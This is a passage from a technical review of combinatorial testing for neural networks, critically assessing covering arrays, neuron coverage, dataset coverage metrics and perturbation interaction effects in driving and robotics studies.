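Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied the changes in a fixed order, starting with blur and ending with translation. They report that other orders had little effect on the predictions, but give no figures. This suggests that order matters little at the settings they used, which the networks tolerated individually, but it is weaker evidence for strong settings, such as those in the earlier example of brightness and contrast.

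### Disagreement between networks

The second measure counts a test as inconsistent if the highest and lowest predictions of the three networks differ by more than a threshold, so it does not assume that the correct angle stays the same. Of the 2,046 tests, 85% were inconsistent at a threshold of 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 32% at 0.3.

These percentages are weak evidence about the effect of combinations, because the networks may also disagree on the clean frame. In the worked example, Autumn predicts −0.83 and Rambo −0.62 on the clean frame, a difference of 0.21. That frame would therefore count as inconsistent at both lower thresholds, as 119 and 102 of its 121 tests did, respectively. A single change could push the difference past the highest threshold too, because the filter lets it move each prediction by 0.1, for a difference of up to 0.41. To attribute the disagreement to combinations, a tester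 would need the same count for the clean frames and the single changes.

A simple remedy is to start only from images on which the networks agree, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) did for image classifiers in *DCT*. Their tool gives unlabelled images to three networks, keeps the images that all three classify alike, transforms them and checks whether the networks still agree. If they do not, at least one network must be wrong, provided the transformations have not changed the right answer. The method still misses cases in which all three make the same mistake.

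### Run time and the number of combined transformations

Wang and colleagues combined between two and five of six transformations, chosen at random rather than from a covering array. They used three networks for MNIST handwritten digits and three for ImageNet photographs. The table gives the range of error counts across the three networks and the run times, whose unit they do not state.

| Transformations combined | Errors, digits | Time, digits | Errors, photographs | Time, photographs |
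|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230–348 | 2.18 | 870–1,017 | 270.8 |
| 3 | 541–695 | 5.5 | 1,127–1,370 | 361.7 |
| 4 | 741–1,073 | 10.8 | 1,616–2,035 | 509.2 |
| 5 | 1,078–1,476 | 21.9 | 2,303–2,716 | 720.4 |

Even with five transformations, DCT was faster than DeepXplore, an earlier tool that calculates its image changes from the networks' weights. DeepXplore took 36.7 on the digits and 943.71 on the photographs.

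Combining more transformations also produced more errors but took more time. On the photographs, going from two transformations to five multiplied both the errors and the run time by about 2.7, so the number of errors per unit of time hardly changed. On the digits, the errors grew four- to fivefold while the run time grew tenfold, so the number of errors per unit of time fell by more than half. With a fixed amount of computing time, a tester would not have found more errors by combining more transformations.

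Wang and colleagues give the number of errors but not the number of images tried, so it is unclear whether images with five transformations fail more often than images with two. Applying five transformations instead of two should take about two and a half times as long, not ten times, so DCT probably tried more images in the longer runs. That alone would produce more errors.

### What neuron coverage proves

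DeepTest and DCT both use neuron coverage to guide the search, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues use it as a second measure of success, but their own results are a reason to doubt it. Rambo consists of three smaller networks, the largest of which has 13,473 neurons. For six of the 19 frames, the pairwise tests increased the number of activated neurons in the largest network more than tenfold. For four of those six, Rambo's steering hardly ever moved by more than 0.1, even though thousands more neurons had become active.

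The size of the increase is also misleading. Each of the six clean frames activated about 780 to 1,150 neurons in this part of Rambo, and adding the pairwise tests raised the totals to about 12,200 to 13,000. Two other clean frames activated about 12,700 and 12,900 neurons on their own. This part of the network appears to be either mostly inactive or mostly active, so a single test that activates it could account for nearly all of the increase.

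*Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a follow-up by the same group (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues), compares the neuron coverage of pairwise tests with that of DeepTest. To represent DeepTest, the group used the single transformations that passed the filter. They left out DeepTest's greedy search because it may produce invalid images. The pairwise sets were usually larger, so for each frame the group drew five random subsets from the pairwise set, each the same size as the set of single transformations. The subsets had higher average coverage than the single transformations for 18 of the 19 frames with Rambo and for all 19 with Chauffeur, though only slightly higher for three of those 19.

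For the frame in the worked example, this means comparing 28 images that have one change each with 28 of the 121 pairwise tests. The follow-up shows that images with several changes activate more neurons than images with one, which is not very surprising. It doesn't show any benefit from covering all the pairs, because a random quarter of a covering array no longer contains every pair.

Some evidence supports neuron coverage. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) describes early work reporting that higher coverage went with a better chance of finding wrong classifications. Tian and colleagues found that coverage varied with the steering angle, and took this as support for using coverage to find diverse behaviour. The rank correlation was strong for one of their networks (0.78) but close to zero for Chauffeur (−0.10) and Rambo (−0.11), the two that Chandrasekaran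 and colleagues later used. All three correlations were statistically significant, but with thousands of frames even a negligible correlation will be significant. They also do not show that coverage is correlated with steering errors.

Later studies tested the connection between coverage and faults more directly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier critical study by Yan and colleagues on a larger scale, with nine networks and four datasets. They compared a coverage-driven tool with gradient-based methods, which use the network's weights to calculate the small pixel changes that most increase its error. The gradient-based methods found more failures, which is to be expected, since they are designed to find failures rather than to increase coverage. The result provides little evidence about transformations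 such as rain or blur.

In their other, more telling experiment, Yang and colleagues divided the coverage tool's test images into those that had raised coverage and those that had not, and retrained networks on each group. They found no significant difference between the resulting networks, although the first group should have produced better ones if coverage identified the more informative tests. They also cite Harel-Canada and colleagues, who modified a gradient-based method to favour images with higher neuron coverage and found that the method became worse at producing failures.

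Coverage-driven tools still have some use, because they seem to find different weaknesses from gradient-based methods. Yang and colleagues found that retraining on images from either approach did not repair the failures found by the other. But a gain in neuron coverage is not a reason to prefer a pairwise set to any other, so a tester has to count the failures each set exposes.

### Pairwise sets against random sets of the same size

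A pairwise set should at least find more failures than a random set of the same size. The follow-up study left that comparison for future work, and nobody seems to have published one for stacked image transformations since. Ahuja and colleagues describe combinatorial testing in what they call a first comparison of testing techniques, but they report experiments only with metamorphic testing and mutation testing, which deliberately alters the network or its training data. Much of the later work that Guo and colleagues survey covers combinations of neurons, output labels or latent features instead.

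In the 2021 experiment, the difference between pairwise and random sets might well have been small. Suppose a tester draws 121 configurations at random, with all levels equally likely. If two families have eleven levels each, counting "absent", the draws would contain about 63% of the 121 pairs between them. For a family with eleven levels and one with four, they would contain about 94%, and for two small families nearly all. A random set would therefore miss pairs mainly between the families with the most levels. Blur is usually one of these families, since all ten blur settings passed the filter for 18 of the 19 frames. Because the networks tolerate blur so easily, pairs that include it may not be the most dangerous ones to miss.

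The nearest published comparison comes from M3-Test, the experiment with questions about images. Wan and Wang describe each of its 400 combined tests by four factors: the type and strength of the change to the image, and the type and strength of the change to the question's wording. Each change has five possible types and four possible strengths. Each of their covering arrays has 25 tests, which together contain every pair of values from any two factors. They also tried 25 random tests and the 25 with the strongest changes.

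They applied these sets to the questions that a model got wrong only when both the image and the wording changed. A set finds such a question if at least one of its 25 tests produces a wrong answer. The figures for covering arrays are averages over 64 arrays.

| Model | Questions to find | Random | Covering array | Strongest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 89 | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| LLaVA | 117 | 40% | 55% | 68% |
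| Qwen2.5-VL | 155 | 43% | 53% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL | 170 | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Covering arrays beat random tests by 6 to 15 percentage points, but part of that lead probably comes from how Wan and Wang replace redundant tests. Some of their changes have no effect. For example, a rule that misspells words at random may not pick any word in a short question. The combined test then repeats a single change that the model has already passed, so they replace it. They choose the replacement at random for a random set, but use the strongest remaining combination for a covering array.

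Only 51% to 56% of the combinations actually altered both the image and the wording and gave consistent results, so on average 11 or 12 of an array's 25 tests were probably replacements. Strong tests alone beat random ones by 15 to 27 points, so they could account for much, perhaps all, of the arrays' lead.

The choice of array also made a large difference. For Qwen2.5-VL, the worst of the 64 arrays found 41% of the questions and the best found 61%. A tester would normally use only one, and an unlucky choice would have done slightly worse than the average random set. For every model, even the best array found fewer questions than the strongest-first order.

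The success of that order doesn't count against covering pairs in itself, because testing every combination at full strength already pairs each type of image change with each type of wording change, in 25 tests. Those tests omit the weaker levels, which take up most of a covering array's tests. When the number of tests is small, it may be better to include fewer levels and choose strong ones, as long as the changes preserve the right answer. Wan and Wang could do this fairly safely because two people had checked a sample of 300 altered questions and found the meaning intact in all of them. There is no such assurance for combinations of strong image filters.

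Results from other models were an even better guide. Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often they had made the other three models fail, on different images, and tested the remaining model with the top 25. For the two Qwen models, this found about 80% of the questions. The ranking takes little compute only if the other models' results already exist, because collecting them would take more than 300,000 model runs.

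None of these tests applied more than one change to the image, so the results do not show how a covering array compares with random tests when each row applies five or six image filters, as in the 25-row table for six families. Nearly all rows in such a table and most random configurations are severe, so the advantage of choosing strong tests might be much smaller.

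## Combinations in simulated scenes and labelled datasets

An image filter can add rain to a photograph taken on a dry day. A driving simulator renders the whole scene from a description, so a tester can also set the traffic and the colour of a pedestrian's shirt. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulated car reacts to what its network detects, which changes the next image. Such a test can end without a collision even if the detector misses a pedestrian in a few frames.

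### A covering array for a street scene

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) presents Sim-ATAV, a tool that uses a covering array to choose simulated scenes. In the test scene, a car drives down a one-way road between parked vehicles. A pedestrian steps out, crosses in front of the car and then turns back. The SqueezeDet network detects vehicles and people in images from the car's single camera, and a simple controller brakes, and steers if necessary, when it predicts a collision.

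| Scene parameter | Parameters | Values of each in the array |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of five other vehicles | 5 | 5 |
| Models of those vehicles | 5 | 5 |
| Colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers | 2 | 5 |
| Fog | 1 | 2 |
| Starting position of the car, position of one other vehicle, walking speed | 3 | 4 |

These parameters allow about 31 billion scenes and contain 2,562 pairs of values. The ACTS tool covered all the pairs in 47 tests. Fog is the only parameter with a level 0, which means that the condition is absent. The others always have some value. For example, a vehicle always has a colour. The array therefore uses few of its tests to cover absent conditions, unlike an array of perturbation families.

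Positions and speeds vary continuously, so testing four values of each can easily miss the dangerous one. Sim-ATAV therefore adds a search. It gives every simulation a number that is positive if the car stayed clear of everything and negative if it hit something, with faster collisions getting more negative numbers. (Tuncali and colleagues call this number "robustness", but it is unrelated to the robustness score.) The search starts from the array test whose number is closest to zero, keeps its colours, models and fog, and varies only the positions and the walking speed. It uses *simulated annealing*, which tries random changes, keeps those that bring the number closer to zero, and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. After at most 50 simulations, it moves on to the array test whose number is next closest to zero.

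Collisions were easy to find in this scene. The search instead targets near misses and very slow collisions, because they show designers where safe behaviour ends. In one array test, the detector missed a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. With the same colours and models but slightly different positions and speed, the car hit it.

Tuncali and colleagues compared three strategies, running each for 20 trials of 200 simulations. On average, the array followed by simulated annealing came closest to zero, followed by the array with a random search, then purely random scenes. This ranking does not show that covering pairs helped, because the purely random strategy never returned to a promising scene, while the other two spent 153 of their 200 simulations doing so. A fairer comparison would include a strategy that starts with 47 random scenes and continues with the same search,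 but they did not test one.

### Collisions from the array and from the search

In their 2019 experiments, Tuncali and colleagues simulated a two-lane road on which a pedestrian walks out past a parked car. They covered triples for the four parameters they considered most critical (the moving car's speed and position in its lane, the pedestrian's speed, and the model of the parked car) and pairs for the rest, which were mostly colours. The resulting *mixed-strength* array has 195 tests. For each of three requirements, they then ran up to 300 more simulations, starting from the array tests that had only just passed.

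| Requirement | Failures among the 195 array tests | Further failures found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| The car must not hit anything | 67 | 5 |
| The camera system must detect visible obstacles in time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision may follow shortly after a detection error | 67 | 12 |

Every violation of the third requirement involves a collision, so the 67 tests in the last row are presumably the same 67 as in the first. If so, every collision in the array followed an error in detecting or locating an object. The errors did not necessarily cause the collisions, because Tuncali and colleagues chose some of the speeds to make braking difficult, and a fast car may hit a pedestrian it detected only slightly late.

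Without a random set of 195 scenes for comparison, a failure rate of one in three is weak evidence about covering arrays. Nor can we tell from the totals how many parameters a failure required. Four example images are more informative. With a blue car and blue trousers, SqueezeDet found both the car and the pedestrian. When both colours changed to white, it missed the car. With a white car of a different model and white trousers, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. Position and orientation were the same throughout, so the car's colour alone does not explain why it was missed. Car model and colour clearly interact, at least in these rendered images.

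### Combinatorial, search-based and random testing compared

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) included a random baseline in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*. They tested two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system in an industrial simulator. Each prototype had a module that detects objects ahead and a function that controls the brakes. The scenes came from the protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. These protocols define seven kinds of situation, such as a stationary car ahead, a car that brakes suddenly, or a child who emerges from behind an obstruction. The researchers combined these situations into a single model with one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, and listed the possible types, movements and positions of each.

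All three methods drew their scenes from this model, and their test sets were of similar size. Combinatorial testing used covering arrays. Search-based testing used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most dangerous scenes found so far. The algorithm can measure danger by, for example, the time left before a collision. Random testing chose scenes at random.

Combinatorial testing at strength 3 found every type of fault on the list that Klück and colleagues used. The genetic algorithm and random testing also found faults, but they did not find every listed type in all experiments. This comparison is better evidence for covering arrays than the Sim-ATAV one, because the methods shared one model and had similar numbers of tests. However, missing a fault that is not on the list would not count against any method. Klück and colleagues also report that combinatorial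 testing had the highest combinatorial coverage, which a covering array guarantees by construction.

A search can find many failures of one type and overlook others because it keeps returning to scenes like the worst ones so far. Sorokin (2024) reports that in two case studies NSGA-II, a common genetic algorithm, was no better than random testing at covering the inputs that reveal failures, even after changes that made its tests more diverse. But results depend on the algorithm, so a covering array that beats one genetic algorithm may not beat another. In a 2018 study by Abdessalem and colleagues, included in NIST's online research collection *Autonomous Systems*, an improved evolutionary search produced 78% more distinct critical scenes than the basic version.

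The same page summarises an experiment by Birkemeyer, Pett and colleagues (2022) with faults planted in a driver-assistance system. Choosing scenes by interaction coverage greatly reduced the number of tests without making them less effective at finding the faults. The result partly depends on which faults the researchers chose, as with the planted errors in the software records.

Klück and colleagues write that the upper limit on the strength needed to test driving functions is still unknown. Their model describes traffic, not image quality, so a three-way fault in it might combine the car's speed, a pedestrian's position and the braking of the car ahead. This leaves open whether strength 3 would also be enough for night, rain and blur.

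### What a simulator leaves unproved

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) report in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* that repeating a driving test can change its outcome, whether in the same simulator or a different one, partly because simulators implement physics differently. A covering array may contain a pair only once, so a single run of each row can miss a failure. If a dangerous pair causes a crash in 60% of runs, a tester who runs its row once will miss the crash 40% of the time. Running each row three times reduces this to about 6% but takes three times as long. One simulation in the 2019 Sim-ATAV experiment took about 40 seconds, so 195 tests took a little over two hours. Sorokin and colleagues propose searching with several simulators together, which should help filter out failures that only one of them produces.

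Different simulators can still render rain in the same unrealistic way. Tuncali and colleagues took SqueezeDet, which had been trained on real street photographs, and trained it further on images from their simulator. The network they tested is not the one that would run in a real car, and its trouble with white paint may come from how the simulator draws it. They also kept their controller simple because they wanted to evaluate a testing method rather than a car. A designer can check a simulated failure by recreating it on a test track, but passes are harder to check because there are many more of them and no particular reason to doubt any one.

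### From a domain model to a list of images

The alternative is to collect photographs, and a covering array can serve as the shopping list. In 2020 Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, described how they do this at Bosch, the car-parts manufacturer. Experts first write a *domain model*, which is a list of the conditions that matter and the possible values of each. Their example is a child who crosses the road at an intersection, and it has ten conditions:

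- time of day (four values)
- state of the street (five, including dry, wet and icy)
- sky (three)
- whether the person is walking, jogging or cycling
- haze or fog, rain, reflections on the road, and shadows on the road (each present or absent)
- adult or child
- high or low contrast between the person and the background

These values allow 11,520 combinations. Gladisch and colleagues add one constraint, that a wet or icy street always has reflections. It excludes 2,304 combinations, leaving 9,216, but removes only two of the 323 pairs (wet without reflections and icy without reflections). PICT, a free tool from Microsoft, covers the remaining 321 pairs in 21 tests, close to the lower bound of 20. Covering triples takes 73 tests, and covering four-way combinations takes 210.

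Each test describes a picture to render or photograph, for example "day, no fog, dry street, cloudy, no rain, no reflections, shadows, child, walking, high contrast". The quality of the list depends on the constraints. With only a rule about reflections, the 321 pairs still include rain on a dry street, so at least one of the 21 tests contains that combination, which could be photographed only in the first moments of a shower. Gladisch and colleagues say that their rule is just an illustration and that a real model would need many more.

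The list can also build on existing images. Eight existing scenes contained 175 of the 321 pairs, and PICT covered the rest with 15 more scenes. Drawing tests at random imitates collecting data without a plan. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs, or 9%, and 50 missed about three. 100 tests usually missed none. For a problem of this size, a team that can collect five times as many images hardly needs the tool.

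A practical difficulty with this approach is that experts forget conditions. Gladisch and colleagues examined this problem with a model of roads and lanes that has 15 conditions and needs 420 tests to cover all pairs. They then added a sixteenth condition, road friction, with four values. Starting from scratch again takes 420 tests, while keeping the old images, which all show normal friction, requires 63 more. But when they gave the old tests random friction values, nine out of ten attempts needed no further tests. Varying conditions that nobody is tracking yet can therefore reduce the number of tests to add later.

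### Coverage of existing photographs

Gladisch and colleagues also measured two public collections of street photographs. Neither had the detailed records of conditions they needed, so they used the object labels instead. They counted a class of object, such as a bus or a traffic light, as present if it filled about 50 pixels or more.

| Images | Number | Classes | Pairs of values | Total two-way coverage |
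|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV dataset | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

In principle, a few pictures could cover every pair of the 34 classes. PICT does it with 13, and the exact formula for on/off families gives eight. Thousands of real photographs fall short because real street scenes are not arranged to cover combinations. For instance, the validation images contain no tunnel, so they cannot show a tunnel together with any other class.

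These figures include pairs in which one or both objects are absent. By the worst-case formula for on/off families, 89.8% coverage guarantees only that 59% of the pairs of classes occur together in at least one training image. The true share is probably higher, because some combinations are missing only because a label has the same value in every image. One such label marks the visible part of the camera's own car, and photographs without it would not be useful.

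Gladisch and colleagues show that a pairwise specification of photographs is feasible and that existing collections have gaps. They did not run a detector on any of these images, so they do not show that filling the gaps would uncover failures.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Total coverage compares a dataset with everything that could occur. A developer often wants to compare it with another dataset, such as the images from the city where the car will drive. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined a measure for this, *set difference combinatorial coverage*. If $A^t$ and $B^t$ are the sets of $t$-way combinations that occur in datasets $A$ and $B$, it is

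$$\mathrm{SDCC}^t(B, A) = \frac{|B^t \setminus A^t|}{|B^t|}$$

This is the share of the combinations in $B$ that are missing from $A$. Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage.

Suppose a network is trained on images of dry days, rainy days and dry nights, then used on dry nights and rainy nights. The training images include both night and rain, so no individual condition is new and the difference at $t=1$ is 0. At $t=2$, the difference is 50%, because one of the two combinations found in use, the rainy night, is missing from the training images. In the other direction, the difference is 67%, because two of the three training combinations (dry day and rainy day) never occur in use. Adding one photograph of a rainy night to the training data would reduce the 50% to 0.

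Lanus and colleagues apply the measure to transfer learning, where a model trained on one dataset has to work on another. According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), they found that a dataset with greater coverage leads to a better model. This result is plausible but hard to interpret, because a dataset with greater coverage is often also larger and more varied in other ways, and either could explain the improvement.

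### Does coverage track errors on natural images?

Li, Ma and colleagues argued against the idea of coverage for neural networks in 2019. They claimed that when a tester divides neuron activations into intervals, almost all the possible combinations of intervals belong to artificial images made to fool the network rather than natural ones. In their first experiments with natural images, the number of errors in a test set was not correlated with its coverage.

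*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, by Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), is a direct reply. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it is, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how much ink it has (four levels), and which of 25 regions it falls into when an autoencoder compresses it. Each image therefore contains six pairs of values.

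In the table, "new" pairs occur only in the rotated images, and "lost" pairs occur only in the upright ones. The last two columns divide the rotated images into those with no new pairs and those with at least one.

| Rotation | Accuracy | New pairs | Lost pairs | Accuracy without a new pair | Accuracy with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
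| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The share of lost pairs rises steadily as accuracy falls, and Cody and colleagues conclude that their results "clearly falsify" the earlier experiments. This is weak evidence for so strong a claim, because anything that increases with rotation, including the angle itself, would correlate with the errors in this table. The share of new pairs, which would worry a developer more, shows no clear trend. Cody and colleagues also report no correlation without the autoencoder factor, which they had added because the other factors hardly respond to rotation. A tester who did not know in advance what would change could not have chosen such a factor.

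Cody and colleagues compare properties of the images in two datasets, whereas Li and colleagues measured combinations of neuron activations within a test set. The experiment therefore also does not test what Li and colleagues criticised, and both results can be right. The new measure does address the complaint about artificial images, because it counts only combinations that occur in at least one of the two datasets.

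The last two columns are more convincing because they compare images with the same rotation. At 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of the images without a new pair and 18% of those with one. Some of this gap may come from the digits themselves. A 0 looks much the same after a quarter turn, so it probably stays in a familiar region and the network probably still recognises it. A 7 probably leaves that region and is misclassified. The new pairs would then mark the digits that rotation makes hardest to recognise, which is useful for finding hard test images but does not mean that the pairs cause the errors.

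The same columns also show that covering an image's combinations does little to guarantee that the network reads it correctly. At 90 degrees, more than two thirds of the images contain no new pair, yet the network misreads 79% of them.

### Choosing new training images by coverage

SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* suggests using missing combinations to choose samples for retraining. Cody and colleagues tried this on digits rotated by 60, 75 and 90 degrees. Further training only on images with new pairs brought no improvement, and mixing such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Drawing additional images from any region of the autoencoder that contained at least one new pair did help. In their explanation, isolated odd cases distort what the network has learned, while a broader sample from the same area does not. For a driving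 dataset, this would mean collecting a variety of ordinary rainy nights, not only the strangest ones.

They also compared a network trained on 9,000 digits at 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On new images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the second network classified about 85% correctly and the first about 73%. But the second was trained on more images, including some at 30 degrees, one of the test angles. The share of new pairs barely differed (7.0% against 7.8%), so coverage probably explains little of the difference in accuracy.

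### Results on other kinds of data

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, acknowledge that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the dataset. They tested the measures on six small tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. For each dataset, they trained classifiers, separated the correctly classified test cases from the misclassified ones, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. This share differed between the two groups in almost every case, which they take as evidence that coverage can predict errors.

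Group size may explain much of this. With the cancer data, a classifier with 92% accuracy leaves about 105 correct and nine incorrect test cases. Nine cases cannot contain as many combinations as 105, so they will miss more of the training combinations, whatever caused the errors. Cody and Freeman find that the difference grows with accuracy, as it would if size were the reason. The only classifier with almost no difference had 48% accuracy, which made the two groups about equally large. Drawing equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases before counting combinations would show whether size is the reason, but Cody and Freeman do not describe such a step.

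Their main proposal is to transform the data first so that classes lie further apart. Across six datasets and three strengths, the best of three transformations increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, left it about the same in five and reduced it in three, all on the rice data. Since they picked the best transformation after seeing the results, the true benefit is likely smaller.

### How often a combination occurs

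All of these measures record only whether a combination is present. *Combinatorial Frequency Differencing*, a NIST white paper listed by Kuhn and colleagues, also counts how often each combination occurs and compares the frequencies in two classes. Its example comes from hardware security, but the two classes could also be a detector's failures and successes. If rainy nights made up 5% of the failures and 1% of the successes, they would deserve a closer look.

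The number of images needed for a combination depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose 20% of a car's images show night and 10% show rain, independently. Then 2% show both, which is 200 out of 10,000. If night and rain each have four equally common severity levels, each pair of levels has about 12 images. A robustness score from 12 images has a margin of error of up to 28 percentage points. Reducing that to three points for every pair of levels would take a dataset of about 850,000 images. If motion blur also has four levels and independently appears in 10% of the images, 20 of the 10,000 images show all three perturbations, too few to cover the 64 combinations of their levels.

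Even these numbers are optimistic. Most of the 200 rainy-night images might come from three drives and show the same streets through the same wet windscreen, so they would contain much less information than 200 independent images. NIST recommends covering arrays for autonomous systems because ordinary testing tends to leave out rare combinations. A team can use an array to identify which combinations to look for, but it still has to wait for the right weather to collect the images.

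### Photographs that differ in other ways

Rainy-night photographs differ from dry daytime ones in more than light and rain. They may show fewer pedestrians, and those pedestrians may wear dark coats or carry umbrellas. A hypothetical detector might find 95% of nearby pedestrians and 60% of distant ones, whatever the weather or time of day. If half the pedestrians in the dry daytime images are distant, it finds 77.5% of all the pedestrians in those images. If four fifths are distant in the rainy-night images, it finds 67%. The score drops by more than ten points even though neither darkness nor rain affects the detector.

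Accidents pose the same problem in an extreme form. The NIST page attributes a fatal crash to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Kuhn's slides list only the first two for what appears to be the same crash. One accident can't show which list is right, because nobody saw what the car would have done if the truck had been lower or at a different angle.

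In a simulator, a tester can render the same street and pedestrian on a dry day, a rainy day, a dry night and a rainy night, so any difference in the detector's output comes from the rendered conditions. A covering array alone does not provide this comparison, because its rows usually differ in many parameters at once. With photographs, the closest equivalent is comparing pictures of the same place in different conditions. This removes some of the other differences between images, but it also discards every rainy-night image without a match, and there were few rainy-night images to begin with.

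## Experiments that apply perturbations singly and together

To find out what combining two perturbations adds to their separate effects, a tester can run the same inputs four times: clean, with each perturbation alone, and with both. The runs give robustness scores $r_0$ for the clean inputs, $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the single perturbations, and $r_{12}$ for the pair. The interaction effect is $r_{12}$ minus the value predicted from the other three scores.

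### The product rule

The usual prediction assumes that each perturbation spares a fixed share of the inputs that the network would otherwise get right. Rain spares $r_1/r_0$ of them and blur spares $r_2/r_0$, so the pair should give

$$\hat r_{12} = r_0 \cdot \frac{r_1}{r_0} \cdot \frac{r_2}{r_0} = \frac{r_1 r_2}{r_0}$$

The clean score $r_0$ is easy to forget. Arif and colleagues predict a joint score of 0.72 from single scores of 0.9 and 0.8, which is right only if the network makes no mistakes on clean images. If its clean score is 0.9, the first perturbation has no effect, and the predicted joint score should be 0.8. Leaving out $r_0$ makes a harmless perturbation appear to lower the score by 0.08. An analyst who measures a joint score of 0.8 will then report a favourable interaction that does not exist.

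The error of the plain product grows with the number of perturbations. If a network has a clean score of 0.8 and six perturbations each leave that score unchanged, the corrected rule predicts 0.8, while the plain product of the six scores predicts 0.26.

### "No interaction" depends on the scale

Instead of using the product rule, an analyst could add the two losses, or multiply the odds of success, $r/(1-r)$, rather than the scores. Some benchmarks compare the pair with the more harmful of its two perturbations. Suppose the clean score is 0.95, the single scores are 0.60 and 0.50, and the measured joint score is 0.20.

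| Prediction | Formula | Predicted score | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses add up | $r_1 + r_2 - r_0$ | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Shares multiply | $r_1 r_2 / r_0$ | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Odds multiply | odds of $r_1$ × odds of $r_2$ ÷ odds of $r_0$ | 0.07 | +0.13 |
| Weaker score decides | $\min(r_1, r_2)$ | 0.50 | −0.30 |

The same four measurements show a harmful interaction on two scales and a favourable one on the other two. The product rule seems the most sensible default for success rates because it has a simple interpretation, that the two perturbations cause failures independently, and because it never predicts a negative score, as adding losses can. But anyone who publishes an interaction effect should also publish the four scores, so that readers can recalculate the interaction on another scale.

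No scale shows what happens to individual images. In this example, if the two perturbations cause failures on entirely different images, the joint score is 0.15. If every image that fails under the milder perturbation also fails under the stronger one, the joint score is 0.50. Any score between these is possible without any interaction failures. To count interaction failures, the tester has to record each input's result under every condition.

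### Image classifiers trained on single changes

Early experiments with image classifiers tested whether training on single changes prepares a network for their combinations. Using their six single changes, Mason and colleagues found that it does so only partly. They then added a common training objective for robustness, which rewards a network for representing differently altered versions of an image in the same way. This improved the results on combinations only marginally. A modular network, whose structure mirrored the way the changes combine, did consistently better. The networks had seen each change on its own in training, so unfamiliarity with the individual changes cannot explain their failures on combinations.

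In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2022) built a benchmark of 69 image sets, some clean, some with one perturbation and some with two. They paired salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) with Gaussian noise and with rotation, applying each pair in both orders. They report that using images with two perturbations improved classifiers' accuracy and robustness. The benchmark covers only these two pairs, both of which include salt-and-pepper noise, so it provides little evidence about pairs such as darkness and blur.

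### Fifteen pairs on a simulated robot arm

The most detailed recent measurements come from robotics. A *vision-language-action policy* is a network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Researchers often test these policies on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated table-top tasks, and score them by the share of runs in which the robot completes the task. These tests are closed-loop, like the driving-simulator tests.

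Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, under six perturbations and all 15 pairs of them, with 2,000 runs for each condition. The perturbations change the layout of objects, the background textures, the lighting, the camera position, the arm's starting pose and the noise in the image. They left out changes to the instruction because the policy largely ignores what it says. (When they asked for a different object, the robot usually still fetched the original one.)

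Their measure of interaction is a covariance. Write $s_{00}$ for the clean success rate, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the single perturbations, $s_{11}$ for the pair, and $T$ for the sum of all four. If the four conditions have equally many runs, a randomly chosen successful run comes from the joint condition with probability $s_{11}/T$, and it contains the first perturbation with probability $(s_{10}+s_{11})/T$. The *compositionality gap* is

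$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{T} - \frac{s_{10}+s_{11}}{T}\cdot\frac{s_{01}+s_{11}}{T}$$

Over the common denominator $T^2$, the numerator is $s_{11}(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11}) - (s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})$. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

This is zero exactly when $s_{11} = s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, so the gap tests the product rule with the correction for the clean score built in.

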